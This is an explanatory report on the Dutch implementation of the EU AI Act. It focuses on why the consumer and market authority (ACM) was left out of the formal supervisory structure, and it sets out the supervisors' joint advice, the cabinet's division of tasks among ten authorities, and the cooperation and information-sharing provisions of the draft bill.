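# The role of the Dutch consumer and market authority (ACM) in supervising the EU AI Act

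## What the AI Act asks of the Netherlands and what the ACM already does

The Autoriteit Consument en Markt (ACM) is the Dutch authority for competition, consumer protection and several regulated markets, such as energy, post and telecommunications. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. National authorities, which each member state must choose, handle most of the enforcement. After advice from Dutch supervisors in 2023 and 2024, the Dutch cabinet plans to name ten authorities. The ACM is not one of them, although it already enforces several laws that apply to the same companies and, in the case of manipulation, to some of the same conduct.

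### The Act's categories

The Act imposes heavier duties on more dangerous uses of AI. Article 5 bans some uses altogether, known as the prohibited practices. The ban closest to the ACM's work concerns AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Others cover social scoring, meaning the rating of people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital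 Omnibus on AI, added two more bans in July 2026. They cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026.

High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements on matters such as data management and risk control, and the organisations that use them also have duties. Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Only a small part of the Act applies to the product laws in Section B of the annex, and the July 2026 amendments moved machinery to that section. Annex III lists eight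 areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), the letter in which the cabinet presented its plan to parliament, puts the number of separate applications in these areas at about thirty.

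The transparency obligations in Article 50 are lighter and apply in every sector. People must be able to tell when they are talking to an AI system, when a system is inferring their emotions, and when an image is a deepfake. A single product can fall under several categories. For example, a web shop's sales chatbot must be recognisable as AI, and if it deceives customers into seriously harmful purchases, the shop may also be breaking the ban on manipulation.

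General-purpose AI models are a separate category. They underlie products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and developers can build them into many different applications.

### Who supervises what

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council also gave the AI Office, a department of the Commission, exclusive competence over many AI systems. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems from financial institutions and law enforcement bodies. The cabinet's letter of April 2026 describes the earlier division, in which member states had to appoint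 authorities for all categories except general-purpose models.

If an AI company's chatbot manipulates its users and the company also made the underlying model, the AI Office handles the case, but if an unrelated Dutch travel agency uses that chatbot to manipulate its customers, national authorities still supervise the agency. A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the rules can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must reply within four months.

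The national bodies that enforce the Act against those who make, sell or use AI systems are called market surveillance authorities, a term from EU product law. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can inspect documentation and data sets, request corrective measures and impose penalties, and any person or organisation can complain to them. *Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single contact point for the public, the Commission and other member states.

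A fundamental rights authority, which already enforces EU law protecting fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, has a more modest role and cannot fine anyone under the Act. *Article 77*, in the European Commission's edition, entitles it to documentation created or kept under the Act and allows it to ask a market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. Since the July 2026 amendments, it has to request the documentation from the market surveillance authority. The Dutch list of fundamental rights authorities includes the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), the national human rights institute and several judicial bodies, but not the ACM.

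For some fields the Act itself points to an authority. The rules are in *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text:

- For high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, the default is the authority that already supervises the product. A member state may choose another one "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination.
- For high-risk AI that financial institutions use in direct connection with their financial services, the default is the existing financial supervisor. Here too a member state may depart from the default.
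- For law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, the member state must choose the data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions, including those on independence. Supervision must also leave the independence of the courts intact.

Article 74 contains no comparable default for the prohibited practices, the transparency obligations, or high-risk AI in areas such as education and employment. Member states can choose the authority for these areas themselves, as long as it meets the general requirements of Article 70, which include impartiality and enough staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The Netherlands could therefore have named the ACM to supervise the ban on manipulation, but was not required to.

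Some provisions involve the ACM even without a designation. Market surveillance authorities must report each year to the national competition authority, which in the Netherlands is the ACM, any findings that may be of interest for competition law. When they plan to give guidance on an AI system in an area that other EU law covers, they must consult the authorities responsible for that law "as appropriate". The ACM's role under these provisions is limited, since it receives information and may be consulted but has no say in the outcome.

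Under the AI Act's original timetable, member states had to publish their list of fundamental rights authorities by 2 November 2024. The bans on certain AI practices applied from 2 February 2025. Member states then had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and adopt national rules on penalties, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* records. Most other rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the last of them a year later, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements. The Netherlands missed the August 2025 deadline. In April 2026 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat acknowledged that the Dutch authorities would have formal powers only once an implementing act was in force, while companies already had to obey the bans.

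### What the ACM already enforces

The *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 18 december 2025* (2025), the formal decision that gives the ACM's officials their supervisory tasks, lists provisions from 23 Dutch laws, on subjects from drinking water to aviation. None of these laws is about AI, but consumer law, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Data Act each give the ACM some involvement with AI.

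**Consumer law.** Dutch law, following an EU directive of 2005, forbids companies from using unfair commercial practices against consumers. A practice is misleading if false or missing information is likely to make the average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. It is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to have the same effect. These rules apply whatever technology a company uses, so the ACM does not have to prove that AI was involved. A false claim that an offer ends tonight is misleading whether it comes from a shop assistant, a banner or a chatbot. The cabinet accepts this reading in its April 2026 letter, where it names the ACM as an authority that can already intervene when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers.

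The ACM leads here, although the financial markets authority (AFM) has its own task of protecting consumers against manipulation by financial institutions. Consumer law only covers traders dealing with consumers, so it does not apply when an employer manipulates staff or a government body manipulates citizens. The ban in the AI Act is not limited to dealings between traders and consumers.

**The Digital Services Act (DSA).** The DSA regulates online services that transmit, store or spread what their users post, such as social networks, marketplaces and webhosting companies. Among other things, it requires them to deal with reports of illegal content and to protect minors. It also bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms (government statement in the Tweede Kamer debate *Uitvoeringswet digitaledienstenverordening*, 2024), but only where neither consumer law nor data protection law already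 covers the practice.

The ACM also leads on the DSA. As the Dutch digital services coordinator, it is responsible for most of the supervision and for coordination between authorities. It has had full enforcement powers only since 4 February 2025, almost a year after the DSA took full effect, because the Dutch implementing act came late (ACM, 2025). This delay is a recent precedent for the gap between obligations and powers under the AI Act. The ACM's powers cover providers established in the Netherlands, while the Commission has direct jurisdiction over the largest platforms and search engines.

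The AP supervises the smaller part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the ACM supervises the rest. The Staatscourant (2024), the official gazette, described an implementing bill under which the AP would supervise two provisions on profiling. According to the AP's assessment of the bill, republished on berthub.eu, one forbids platforms to show advertising based on profiling with sensitive personal data, a legal category that includes health and religion, and the other forbids them to show profiled advertising to users they know to be minors. The ACM's annual report on the DSA, *Digital Services Act Jaarverslag 2025*, lists a third provision for the AP, Article 27, which requires platforms to explain how their recommender systems rank what users see.

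In 2025 the ACM received 727 complaints, up from 256 the year before. The AP received 33 and forwarded all of them to the ACM. The ACM sent 316 of the 727 to coordinators in other member states because the companies were established there. Complaint numbers are a crude measure of who does the work, but they suggest that both the public and the AP treat the ACM as the first point of contact. In the same year the ACM opened an investigation into the sale of vapes to minors through Snapchat, which it now pursues with the Commission, and made preliminary inquiries into how the gaming platform Roblox protects children. It also chairs the DSA Kamer, a forum in which twelve Dutch authorities exchange knowledge about enforcing the DSA, so it has some practice in coordinating other supervisors on a broad digital law.

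The ACM only assists in enforcing the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This law restrains "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. In its *Focus on the digital economy 2026*, the ACM names seven of them: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The DMA affects AI less directly than consumer law does, mainly through the virtual assistants and cloud computing services it can cover.

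The Commission takes the main decisions about gatekeepers and imposes the fines. The ACM has been able to investigate possible breaches in the Netherlands since 10 March 2025 (ACM, 2025), but a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that national agencies could not "take any enforcement decision". The ACM and the Commission can also investigate jointly. In their first joint investigation, which the ACM announced as a study of the cloud market, the Commission provisionally concluded that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services must comply with the gatekeeper rules, according to the ACM's summary.

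The **Data Act** gives users of connected devices, from cars to solar inverters, access to the data those devices collect, and makes it easier to switch between cloud providers. It regulates the data and computing services that many AI products need, while other laws govern how those products behave. Since 21 November 2025, the ACM has enforced it against device makers and cloud providers headquartered in the Netherlands. The ACM leads and coordinates supervision, and the AP again has the smaller role. It supervises the provisions on personal data and Chapter 5, which covers government requests for data in exceptional situations.

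The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Beslisnota verslag Uitvoeringswet Dataverordening* (2025), a briefing note for the minister, explains this division. Officials chose the ACM for its expertise in cloud services, market regulation and consumer protection. They reserved Chapter 5 for the AP because it requires judging whether a public body's use of data is lawful and proportionate, which they considered a different kind of work.

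## The supervisors' position: the ACM as a partner without formal AI Act powers

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the Dutch ministers responsible for economic affairs and digitalisation asked the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, how the Netherlands should organise its enforcement. The AP also coordinates the supervision of algorithms, and the RDI chaired a working group of supervisors on AI. They gave their joint advice in three letters, dated 7 November 2023, 16 May 2024 and 7 November 2024. They proposed that the AP enforce the parts of the Act closest to the ACM's work, and that the ACM contribute as a partner using its existing powers.

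### How the advice came about

Many supervisors besides the two signatories took part. RDI's *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly* (2024), a press release on the second letter, puts their number at 20. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the last of the letters, describes workshops, exchanges of notes and regular talks between directors. It also reprints the first two letters as annexes. The supervisors wanted to deal with the complexity of the Act among themselves instead of passing it on to the organisations they supervise.

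Two bodies approved each letter before it went to the government: the Inspectieraad, which is the council of the national inspectorates, and the algorithm and AI chamber of the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (SDT), a platform on which digital supervisors cooperate. The ACM founded the SDT in 2021 with the AFM, the AP and the media authority, according to the SDT's *Effectief digitaal toezicht cruciaal voor verantwoorde digitalisering*. The ACM therefore probably accepted its place in the advice, although the letters do not record what it argued or whether it wanted a larger role. The AP co-signed the advice, which gave it most of the new work.

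### From two options to one broad authority

The first letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023), left the main choice open. Products such as toys and lifts already had market surveillance authorities, and the supervisors thought these could also deal with the AI inside the products. Most of the areas in what is now Annex III had no such authority. For each of them the supervisors saw two options:

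- The government could give the formal powers to the nearest sector supervisor. In education, for instance, this would be the education inspectorate. The supervisor's role and reach might have to change.
- It could give them to one authority with a broad remit, which would work with the sector supervisor and draw on its knowledge.

The government could choose differently for each area, but it would need a broad authority in any case, because some areas, such as access to public services, did not belong to any one sector supervisor. This favoured the second option from the start, since adding another area to the broad authority's work would probably cost less than preparing a new authority for that area alone.

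The first letter mentions competition and consumer law among the fields that bear on AI, but does not name the ACM. The supervisors wrote that the bodies responsible for these fields must be able to take an active role in AI supervision and have the means to do so. They also expected some supervisors to build up AI knowledge for their own work without becoming market surveillance authorities. A year later, they proposed this role for the ACM.

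By May 2024 the supervisors had gone through Annex III area by area, comparing each supervisor's goals, mandate and powers with what the Act requires. They concluded that in most areas the sector supervisor was not the obvious choice.

The supervisors first argue that a sector supervisor enforcing the AI Act would also have to oversee companies outside its sector. Sector supervisors know how schools, employers or government bodies use AI, but the Act covers the whole chain, from the provider that develops a system, through importers and distributors, to the organisation that uses it. The provider may have no other connection with the sector. For example, the education inspectorate would have to supervise software companies as well as schools.

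The work would also be different in kind, because the Act is largely product law. An authority must judge whether a system meets the Act's requirements and, if necessary, have it taken off the market. It does this under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which most sector supervisors have no experience with.

Another difficulty was the range of fundamental rights involved. Sector supervisors protect particular rights in parts of their work, but an authority for Annex III must understand risks to fundamental rights in general, including equal treatment, privacy and legal protection.

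Each sector supervisor would therefore have needed a considerably wider mandate, new powers and its own AI specialists for a task that did not fit well with its existing purpose. The supervisors considered this ineffective and inefficient. In the RDI press release, AP chair Aleid Wolfsen added that companies developing such AI often serve more than one sector, so a single authority can keep a better overview.

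The AP was not a market surveillance authority either. In the second letter, as reprinted by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI, the AP acknowledged that product supervision works differently from data protection and planned to set up the new task separately within its organisation. It did have a department for algorithms and experience with risks to fundamental rights and with companies that develop AI. But much of the argument is about cost, since the government would have to prepare one authority for most areas instead of several.

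The supervisors proposed the AP for most of Annex III, with two main exceptions. AI in critical infrastructure would go to the RDI and the transport and environment inspectorate (ILT), which already supervise that infrastructure. Credit scoring and insurance pricing by financial institutions would go to the AFM and the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB). The second exception followed the Act's default. The supervisors also thought that, because financial law and the AI Act overlap, the two could only be applied consistently if the same authorities enforced both.

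The ACM is not listed as a supervisor for any area of Annex III, so the May 2024 comparison was mainly about bodies such as the education and labour inspectorates, whose work differs a good deal from the ACM's. In the third letter, the supervisors extended the comparison's conclusion to the prohibited practices. They wrote that not every supervisor with an interest in these fields could be equipped as a market surveillance authority, and that the role would not suit the existing tasks of some supervisors. They did not specify which of these objections applied to the ACM.

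### Where the advice places the ACM

The third letter names eight supervisors with which the market surveillance authorities should in any case cooperate. The ACM is one of them, along with the inspectorates for education, labour, health care, justice and security, and taxes and benefits. The other two are the AFM and DNB, which, unlike the ACM, would have formal powers in their own field.

The ACM's clearest connection with the Act is through the prohibited practices. There were eight when the supervisors wrote, and they proposed the following division, shown here with the change they made in the third letter:

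| Prohibited practice | Other supervisors involved | Proposed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification for law enforcement | Justice and security inspectorate | AP |
| Biometric categorisation | None | AP |
| Emotion recognition | None | AP |
| Scraping of facial images | None | AP |
| Predictive policing | Justice and security inspectorate | AP |
| Manipulation | ACM and AFM | AP; AFM for financial institutions |
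| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | ACM and AFM | AP; AFM for financial institutions |
| Social scoring | ACM | AP |

The supervisors chose the AP for the first five because these bans are closely related to high-risk uses in Annex III that the AP would also supervise. For example, the Act bans some forms of biometric identification and treats others as high-risk, so it makes sense for one authority to decide which category a system falls into. The bans on biometrics and scraping also share concepts with data protection law.

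This argument does not work for the bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring, and the supervisors gave three other reasons for assigning these to the AP. These bans also touch on data protection, privacy and the prevention of surveillance. The AP would already be enforcing most of the other bans, so adding these three would be more efficient. It also had a coordinating role for algorithms. Only the first reason concerns the content of the bans, and it does not cover every case, since a chatbot can mislead customers without using personal data.

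The supervisors acknowledged that the bans on manipulation and exploitation overlap with, or at least border on, consumer law and the DSA, and that the ban on social scoring has a similar but weaker connection. They therefore proposed the AP as supervisor "in principle", but stressed that it must cooperate closely with the ACM, exchange information with it and align its supervision strategy with the ACM's. The ACM's role would go beyond occasional consultation, but the AP would decide whether a company had broken a ban and what penalty to impose.

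The supervisors proposed a larger role for the AFM than for the ACM. In May 2024 they called it "conceivable" that the AFM would enforce the bans on manipulation and exploitation in financial services, and in November they recommended that it do so. Unlike the ACM, the AFM already had a proposed role under Annex III, which the supervisors could extend to the bans. They did not discuss having the ACM enforce the bans against ordinary traders.

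The ACM's work also overlaps with the transparency obligations. Here, too, the supervisors preferred a single authority to a division along the lines of Annexes I and III. Many chatbots and image generators are not high-risk, while others are used in several high-risk areas. Under a divided system, several authorities could interfere with each other's work, and another would have to supervise everything outside the two annexes. The transparency obligations are also meant to prevent deception and protect trust in information, a different purpose from that of the high-risk requirements, which is to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

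Preventing deception is close to what the ACM does under consumer law, but the supervisors again proposed the AP, except for financial institutions. They wrote that the task suited the AP's broad role under Annex III and that the duties on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are closely related to data protection law. They also expected the responsible authority to need regular contact with the AI Office. They did not compare the AP's suitability for the task with the ACM's.

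Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI described how the AI Act relates to the ACM's existing work. The duty to label AI-generated content can help online platforms tackle disinformation, which relates to the ACM's supervision of the DSA. Consumer law becomes relevant when an AI system deals directly with a consumer, for example through recommendation systems, reviews or manipulative interface designs. The market surveillance authorities would have to decide with the ACM and others who could best deal with a problem. The media authority is in a similar position, because it supervises broadcasters and video platforms that may spread deepfakes.

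The ACM could also take part in the regulatory sandbox, where authorities help developers comply with the Act while a system is still being built or tested. The AP and RDI would coordinate the sandbox, and the authority that might later have to supervise the system would lead each project. The supervisors mentioned the ACM among those that could join when a project required it, and wanted all supervisors to be invited at the start of every project. In a project on a shopping assistant, for example, the ACM would not lead, but it could explain what consumer law requires so that the developer does not design a product that satisfies the AI Act and breaks another law.

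The supervisors recommended "in any case" the human rights institute and the AP as fundamental rights authorities. They did not propose the ACM, so it would also lack the right to documentation that comes with this role.

### How an outside partner would cooperate

The supervisors wanted their partners, the sector and domain supervisors, to have a say in the priorities of market surveillance and to report risks without waiting for an authority to ask for help. Where appropriate, the partners would also be involved in the work of the AI Board, in which the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The AP and RDI would share their technical knowledge, and staff could work temporarily at another supervisor. Market surveillance was supposed to strengthen existing supervision and leave its powers intact.

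If something went wrong with an AI system, the supervisors would first have to decide which of them could best intervene. For example, a web shop might buy a chatbot that pressures customers into purchases. The AP might act against the developer or the shop under the AI Act, while the ACM might act against the shop under consumer law. Both actions could be justified, but without coordination the shop might face two investigations into the same conduct, or each authority might leave the case to the other.

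Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI themselves identified the weakness in this plan. The AI Act and the EU regulation on market surveillance contain principles for cooperation between market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights authorities, but supervisors such as the ACM fall outside that formal framework, so they can probably rely on those rules only to a limited extent. Yet the advice calls their role indispensable. The supervisors therefore asked the government for a separate legal basis to cooperate, set joint priorities and share information about incidents, risks and current investigations.

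The supervisors wanted the implementing act to provide for one multilateral cooperation agreement among all supervisors involved. The AP and RDI would organise the process, and the act would give them a formal coordinating task. The agreement would settle when supervisors inform each other, how they interpret shared terms, when they advise each other and what they do when their powers overlap. It should also spare companies duplicate requests for information. The supervisors could add practical arrangements on funding, staff and research facilities, and update the agreement as they gained experience. Supervisors that often work together could make more detailed bilateral agreements.

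The agreement would also have to cover disagreements between supervisors. The advice gives the example of a system for assessing pupils that almost every secondary school uses and that turns out not to meet the Act's requirements, so it may discriminate. The market surveillance authority could order the producer to recall and repair it, and restrict its use in the meantime, but schools would suddenly lose a tool they depend on. The authority would therefore need to plan the intervention with the education inspectorate. The supervisors suggested that they warn each other of planned interventions and agree beforehand on how to handle differences of opinion. They did not propose letting one supervisor overrule another, and they emphasised that each would remain independent.

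The ACM and AP already have a bilateral agreement, which they renewed less than three months after the third letter. The agreement, *Samenwerkingsprotocol tussen Autoriteit Consument en Markt en Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2025), contains much of what the supervisors wanted for AI. The two authorities check whether their powers overlap in a case, try not to pursue the same company separately for the same matter, and can form a joint team. They interpret legal terms consistently where possible and respond to each other's requests for assistance within two weeks. If one does not act within a reasonable time, the other can give it a final two weeks and then take up the case.

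The protocol has chapters on spam, data security, cookies and data governance, but none on the AI Act, and some of its rules do not fit the AP's proposed new task. When powers overlap, the ACM concentrates on cases that mainly concern its own laws, and the AP on cases that mainly concern data protection. This division does not determine which authority should lead when the AP is acting under the AI Act and the ACM under consumer law. The rule on taking over cases also has limited use, because it applies only if the second authority has the necessary powers. The ACM therefore could not continue an AI Act investigation that the AP had dropped, although it could open its own consumer case.

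The ACM could share information with the AP more easily than the AP could share it with the ACM. The protocol cites a law that allows the ACM to give the AP data where this is necessary for the proper performance of statutory tasks. For data going from the AP to the ACM, it cites only a provision on data about the processing of personal data. If the AP discovered a manipulative system that used no personal data, the protocol would offer no clear basis for passing the findings to the ACM. The broad legal basis for sharing information that the supervisors wanted was meant to close this sort of gap. It would cover everyone involved in supervising AI, subject to the protection of personal data and trade secrets and to the special restrictions in financial law.

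The chapter on data governance shows how a specific legal provision can support cooperation. The ACM supervises services that arrange data sharing, and by law it must ask the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) for advice when it registers such a service and personal data are involved. The two supervisors agreed that the AP must normally advise on an application for recognition within seven weeks, which leaves the ACM time to decide within its own twelve-week limit. A similar provision for the AI Act could require the AP to consult the ACM before deciding a case of consumer manipulation. The joint advice does not propose such a provision and leaves these details to agreements the supervisors would make later.

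Cooperation on this scale also costs money. In the second letter the supervisors wrote that they could take on tasks only with sufficient funds and staff, and they explicitly included partners without formal powers. Consulting each other, setting joint priorities and exchanging knowledge take staff time even if a partner never opens a case under the Act. The supervisors named no amounts, but warned that funding might be incomplete because the partners fall under different ministries and it was unclear who would pay for their part. In November 2024 they repeated that the advice would work only if the government met the conditions on staff and finance.

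## The cabinet's position: ten market surveillance authorities, without the ACM

The cabinet replied to the joint advice on 20 April 2026, seventeen months after the last of the three letters. State secretary W.J.M. Aerdts sent parliament a letter on the planned supervision, and on the same day the government opened a six-week public consultation on the implementing bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, the cabinet adopted most of the advice. The cabinet kept the ACM outside the formal structure, as the supervisors had proposed, but the bill gives partners such as the ACM less than the supervisors had asked for.

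### The rule and the ten authorities

The cabinet wants organisations to deal with supervisors they already know. If an existing supervisor's expertise and powers fit an area, that supervisor will also be responsible for the AI in it. The AP gets the areas where no existing supervisor fits well. The cabinet gives two reasons for this: the AP is used to working across sectors, and a single authority for these areas prevents further fragmentation. The result is ten market surveillance authorities:

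| Authority | Area under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AP (data protection) | Prohibited practices; transparency obligations; most of Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment, public services, law enforcement and migration |
| RDI (digital infrastructure) | Radio equipment; critical infrastructure, shared with the ILT |
| AFM (financial markets) | For financial institutions: bans on manipulation and exploitation, transparency, credit scoring, insurance pricing |
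| DNB (central bank) | For financial institutions: transparency, credit scoring, insurance pricing |
| ILT (transport and environment) | Recreational craft; cableways; critical infrastructure, shared with the RDI |
| NVWA (food and consumer products) | Toys; gas appliances; machinery and protective equipment for consumers |
| NLA (labour) | Lifts; pressure equipment; equipment for explosive atmospheres; machinery and protective equipment for professional use |
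| IGJ (health care) | Medical devices, including diagnostic tests |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | High-risk AI of the courts, including the Supreme Court |
| President of the Council of State's judicial division | High-risk AI of that division |

The cabinet assigns credit scoring and insurance pricing outside the financial sector to the AP. An energy supplier that uses AI to assess the creditworthiness of new customers would therefore presumably answer to the AP for that system, although the ACM supervises the energy market.

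The cabinet's rule does not fully explain why the ban on manipulation goes to the AP. In its letter, the cabinet argues that manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities can occur in any field, including those without a sector supervisor, and often involve personal data. It makes an exception for the AFM because the AFM already enforces laws that protect consumers from manipulation by financial institutions, such as the rules on misleading information. The ACM enforces comparable laws for most other traders, but the cabinet does not discuss an exception for the ACM.

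### Differences from the joint advice

The supervisors had proposed two main exceptions to the AP's role in Annex III: critical infrastructure and finance. The cabinet adds the courts, because the AI Act prohibits supervision that harms judicial independence. The two judicial authorities would have unusually weak powers, because the bill excludes them from its enforcement chapter and they could not impose fines under it. Someone who believes that a court has broken the AI Act could ask the procurator general to seek a ruling from the Supreme Court.

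The cabinet follows the advice on financial institutions, but the letter and the bill differ slightly. The letter assigns the AFM supervision of two bans, on manipulation and on exploitation. The bill designates the AP, the AFM and DNB together for all prohibited practices and leaves the division of companies among them to a later ministerial regulation. In its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), an assessment of whether it could carry out the new tasks, the AFM interprets the draft as also assigning it the bans on social scoring and on predicting whether someone will commit a crime. The letter assigns the transparency obligations to both the AFM and DNB, but the bill omits DNB.

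The exception for finance covers about 6,600 firms that hold an AFM licence. The AFM would also enforce some of the bans and the transparency obligations at about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds that DNB licenses.

The later regulation cannot add the ACM to the authorities named in the bill. It can only limit those authorities to certain categories of companies. To give the ACM power over manipulation by web shops, for example, the government or parliament would have to change the bill itself.

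The RDI becomes the single contact point and shares coordination with the AP. The bill names the Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate for both roles, while the letter assigns the work to the RDI.

The AP had already planned to keep its AI Act work separate from data protection, and the bill would make this a legal requirement. One board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act, and the board could take a decision under the Act only if this member voted for it. The AP would also need separate staff for the two tasks, except in support services. This weakens one argument for choosing the AP, that it can build on its data protection experience, because its AI Act branch would partly be a new supervisor within an existing organisation. But the separation also makes the AP less likely to treat consumer manipulation mainly as a privacy matter.

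### What the letter and the bill provide for the ACM

The cabinet names the ACM only once in its letter, as a body that can already act against algorithms that mislead consumers. The same passage mentions the RDI's existing supervision of algorithms in telecom networks and the AP's powers over personal data. Elsewhere in the letter, the cabinet gives AI Act powers to the RDI and the AP but not to the ACM. A diagram that the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat attached to the letter includes a group of "other relevant" sector supervisors without naming them. The ACM presumably belongs to this group.

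Some commercial guides to the AI Act nevertheless list the ACM as the supervisor for cases that no other authority covers. Neither the letter nor the bill gives it this task, and the bill's text does not mention the ACM.

Chapter 5 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, on cooperation, would affect the ACM most. It treats the designated authorities very differently from outside supervisors.

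The designated authorities must conclude and publish a cooperation protocol in which they agree to interpret the Act's terms as uniformly as possible. They may share information with each other when one of them needs it for its work under the Act. The ACM would not be a party to the protocol.

For outside supervisors the bill contains only a provision on sharing information, Article 5.2. It works in two steps. First, a ministerial regulation must name the market surveillance authorities and the outside bodies that may exchange information. The outside body must investigate crimes or supervise compliance with the law, and the ACM meets this description. After that, the authorities may share information under the following conditions:

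- A market surveillance authority may give information to the outside body if that body needs it for a statutory task connected with the development, sale or use of AI systems.
- The outside body may give information about AI systems to the market surveillance authority if that authority needs it for its work under the AI Act.

Consumer law has no special connection with AI, but it covers how companies use AI on consumers, so the ACM's work probably meets the first condition.

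The existing protocol between the ACM and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) gives the AP no clear basis for passing on findings that do not concern personal data. Article 5.2 could solve this problem, but only if the regulation names both authorities. Suppose the AP investigates a web shop's sales chatbot and discovers that the shop has instructed it to invent discounts that end tonight. Under Article 5.2, the AP could send this evidence to the ACM, which could then act against the shop under consumer law.

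Even if the regulation names the ACM, the article only permits the exchange of information. The AP would not have to consult the ACM before deciding whether a company had manipulated consumers, and the two would not have to agree on who acts first. The AP and the RDI had wanted the law to provide for one cooperation agreement among all supervisors, including those without formal powers. The bill requires an agreement only among the designated authorities, with separate arrangements for fundamental rights authorities. The ACM and the AP could still add a chapter on AI to their own protocol if both agreed.

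The bill's provisions on shared expertise are also narrower than the advice. They allow the minister and the AP to build knowledge and technical infrastructure and make them available to the other market surveillance authorities, but do not mention partners outside this group. The same applies to the regulatory sandbox, which the market surveillance authorities would run together. Supervisors of certain products in Section B of Annex I can join by ministerial regulation, but the bill contains no similar route for the ACM. The authorities could presumably still ask the ACM for informal advice on a project.

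The Minister of Economic Affairs and Climate could partly make up for this with policy rules. Under Article 6.2, the minister may set rules on how the AP applies the chapters on the sandbox and on cooperation, except for high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as law enforcement and migration. These rules could, for instance, set out when the AP should share information with the ACM. They would give the ACM a less secure position than a duty in the act itself, because they would be easier to change.

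The bill contains few such duties, partly by design. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the government wants a "pure and low-burden" implementation that adds no substantive rules unless they are strictly necessary. However, this aim is mainly a reason not to impose extra rules on companies. A duty for the AP to consult the ACM would apply only to the supervisors, and it might spare companies a second investigation.

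The bill's explanatory memorandum acknowledges that the areas of application are not always clearly separated, as the banking association NVB notes in its consultation response. This makes the later ministerial regulations more important, because the division of work and the ACM's access to information both depend on them.

### The list of fundamental rights authorities

The ACM could have had a more limited formal role as a fundamental rights authority. The government settled the first version of this list well before it chose the market surveillance authorities. In *Vaststelling autoriteiten voor de bescherming van de grondrechten onder de EU AI-verordening* (2024), a letter of 19 November 2024, minister Dirk Beljaarts and state secretaries Zsolt Szabó and T.H.D. Struycken named six bodies:

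- the human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which also deals with equal treatment;
- the AP;
- the procurator general at the Supreme Court;
- the president of the Council of State's judicial division;
- the boards of two specialised appeal courts, the Centrale Raad van Beroep for social security and the civil service, and the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven for economic regulation.

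The supervisors had recommended the first two. The government added the judicial bodies because they supervise data protection within the courts. It called the list a "living document" and was still examining whether to add other authorities, but the April 2026 letter contains the same six.

The government did not explain why it left out the ACM, whose main fields are competition and consumer law. The AFM counts consumer protection among the fundamental rights that the AI Act protects. If the AFM is right, the ACM would also have an argument for a place on the list.

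A place on the list would help the ACM only a little, because the role is limited to the high-risk uses in Annex III. The ACM's work overlaps mostly with the bans and the transparency obligations. A manipulative sales chatbot, for example, will often not be a high-risk system.

### How the EU amendments changed the plan

The EU began to amend the AI Act while the Dutch bill was still in preparation. The European Commission proposed the changes in its *digitale omnibus inzake AI* on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached an agreement on 6 May 2026, about two weeks after the Dutch consultation opened, and the amending regulation followed in July. The cabinet had expected changes and promised to include them in the bill where necessary and possible.

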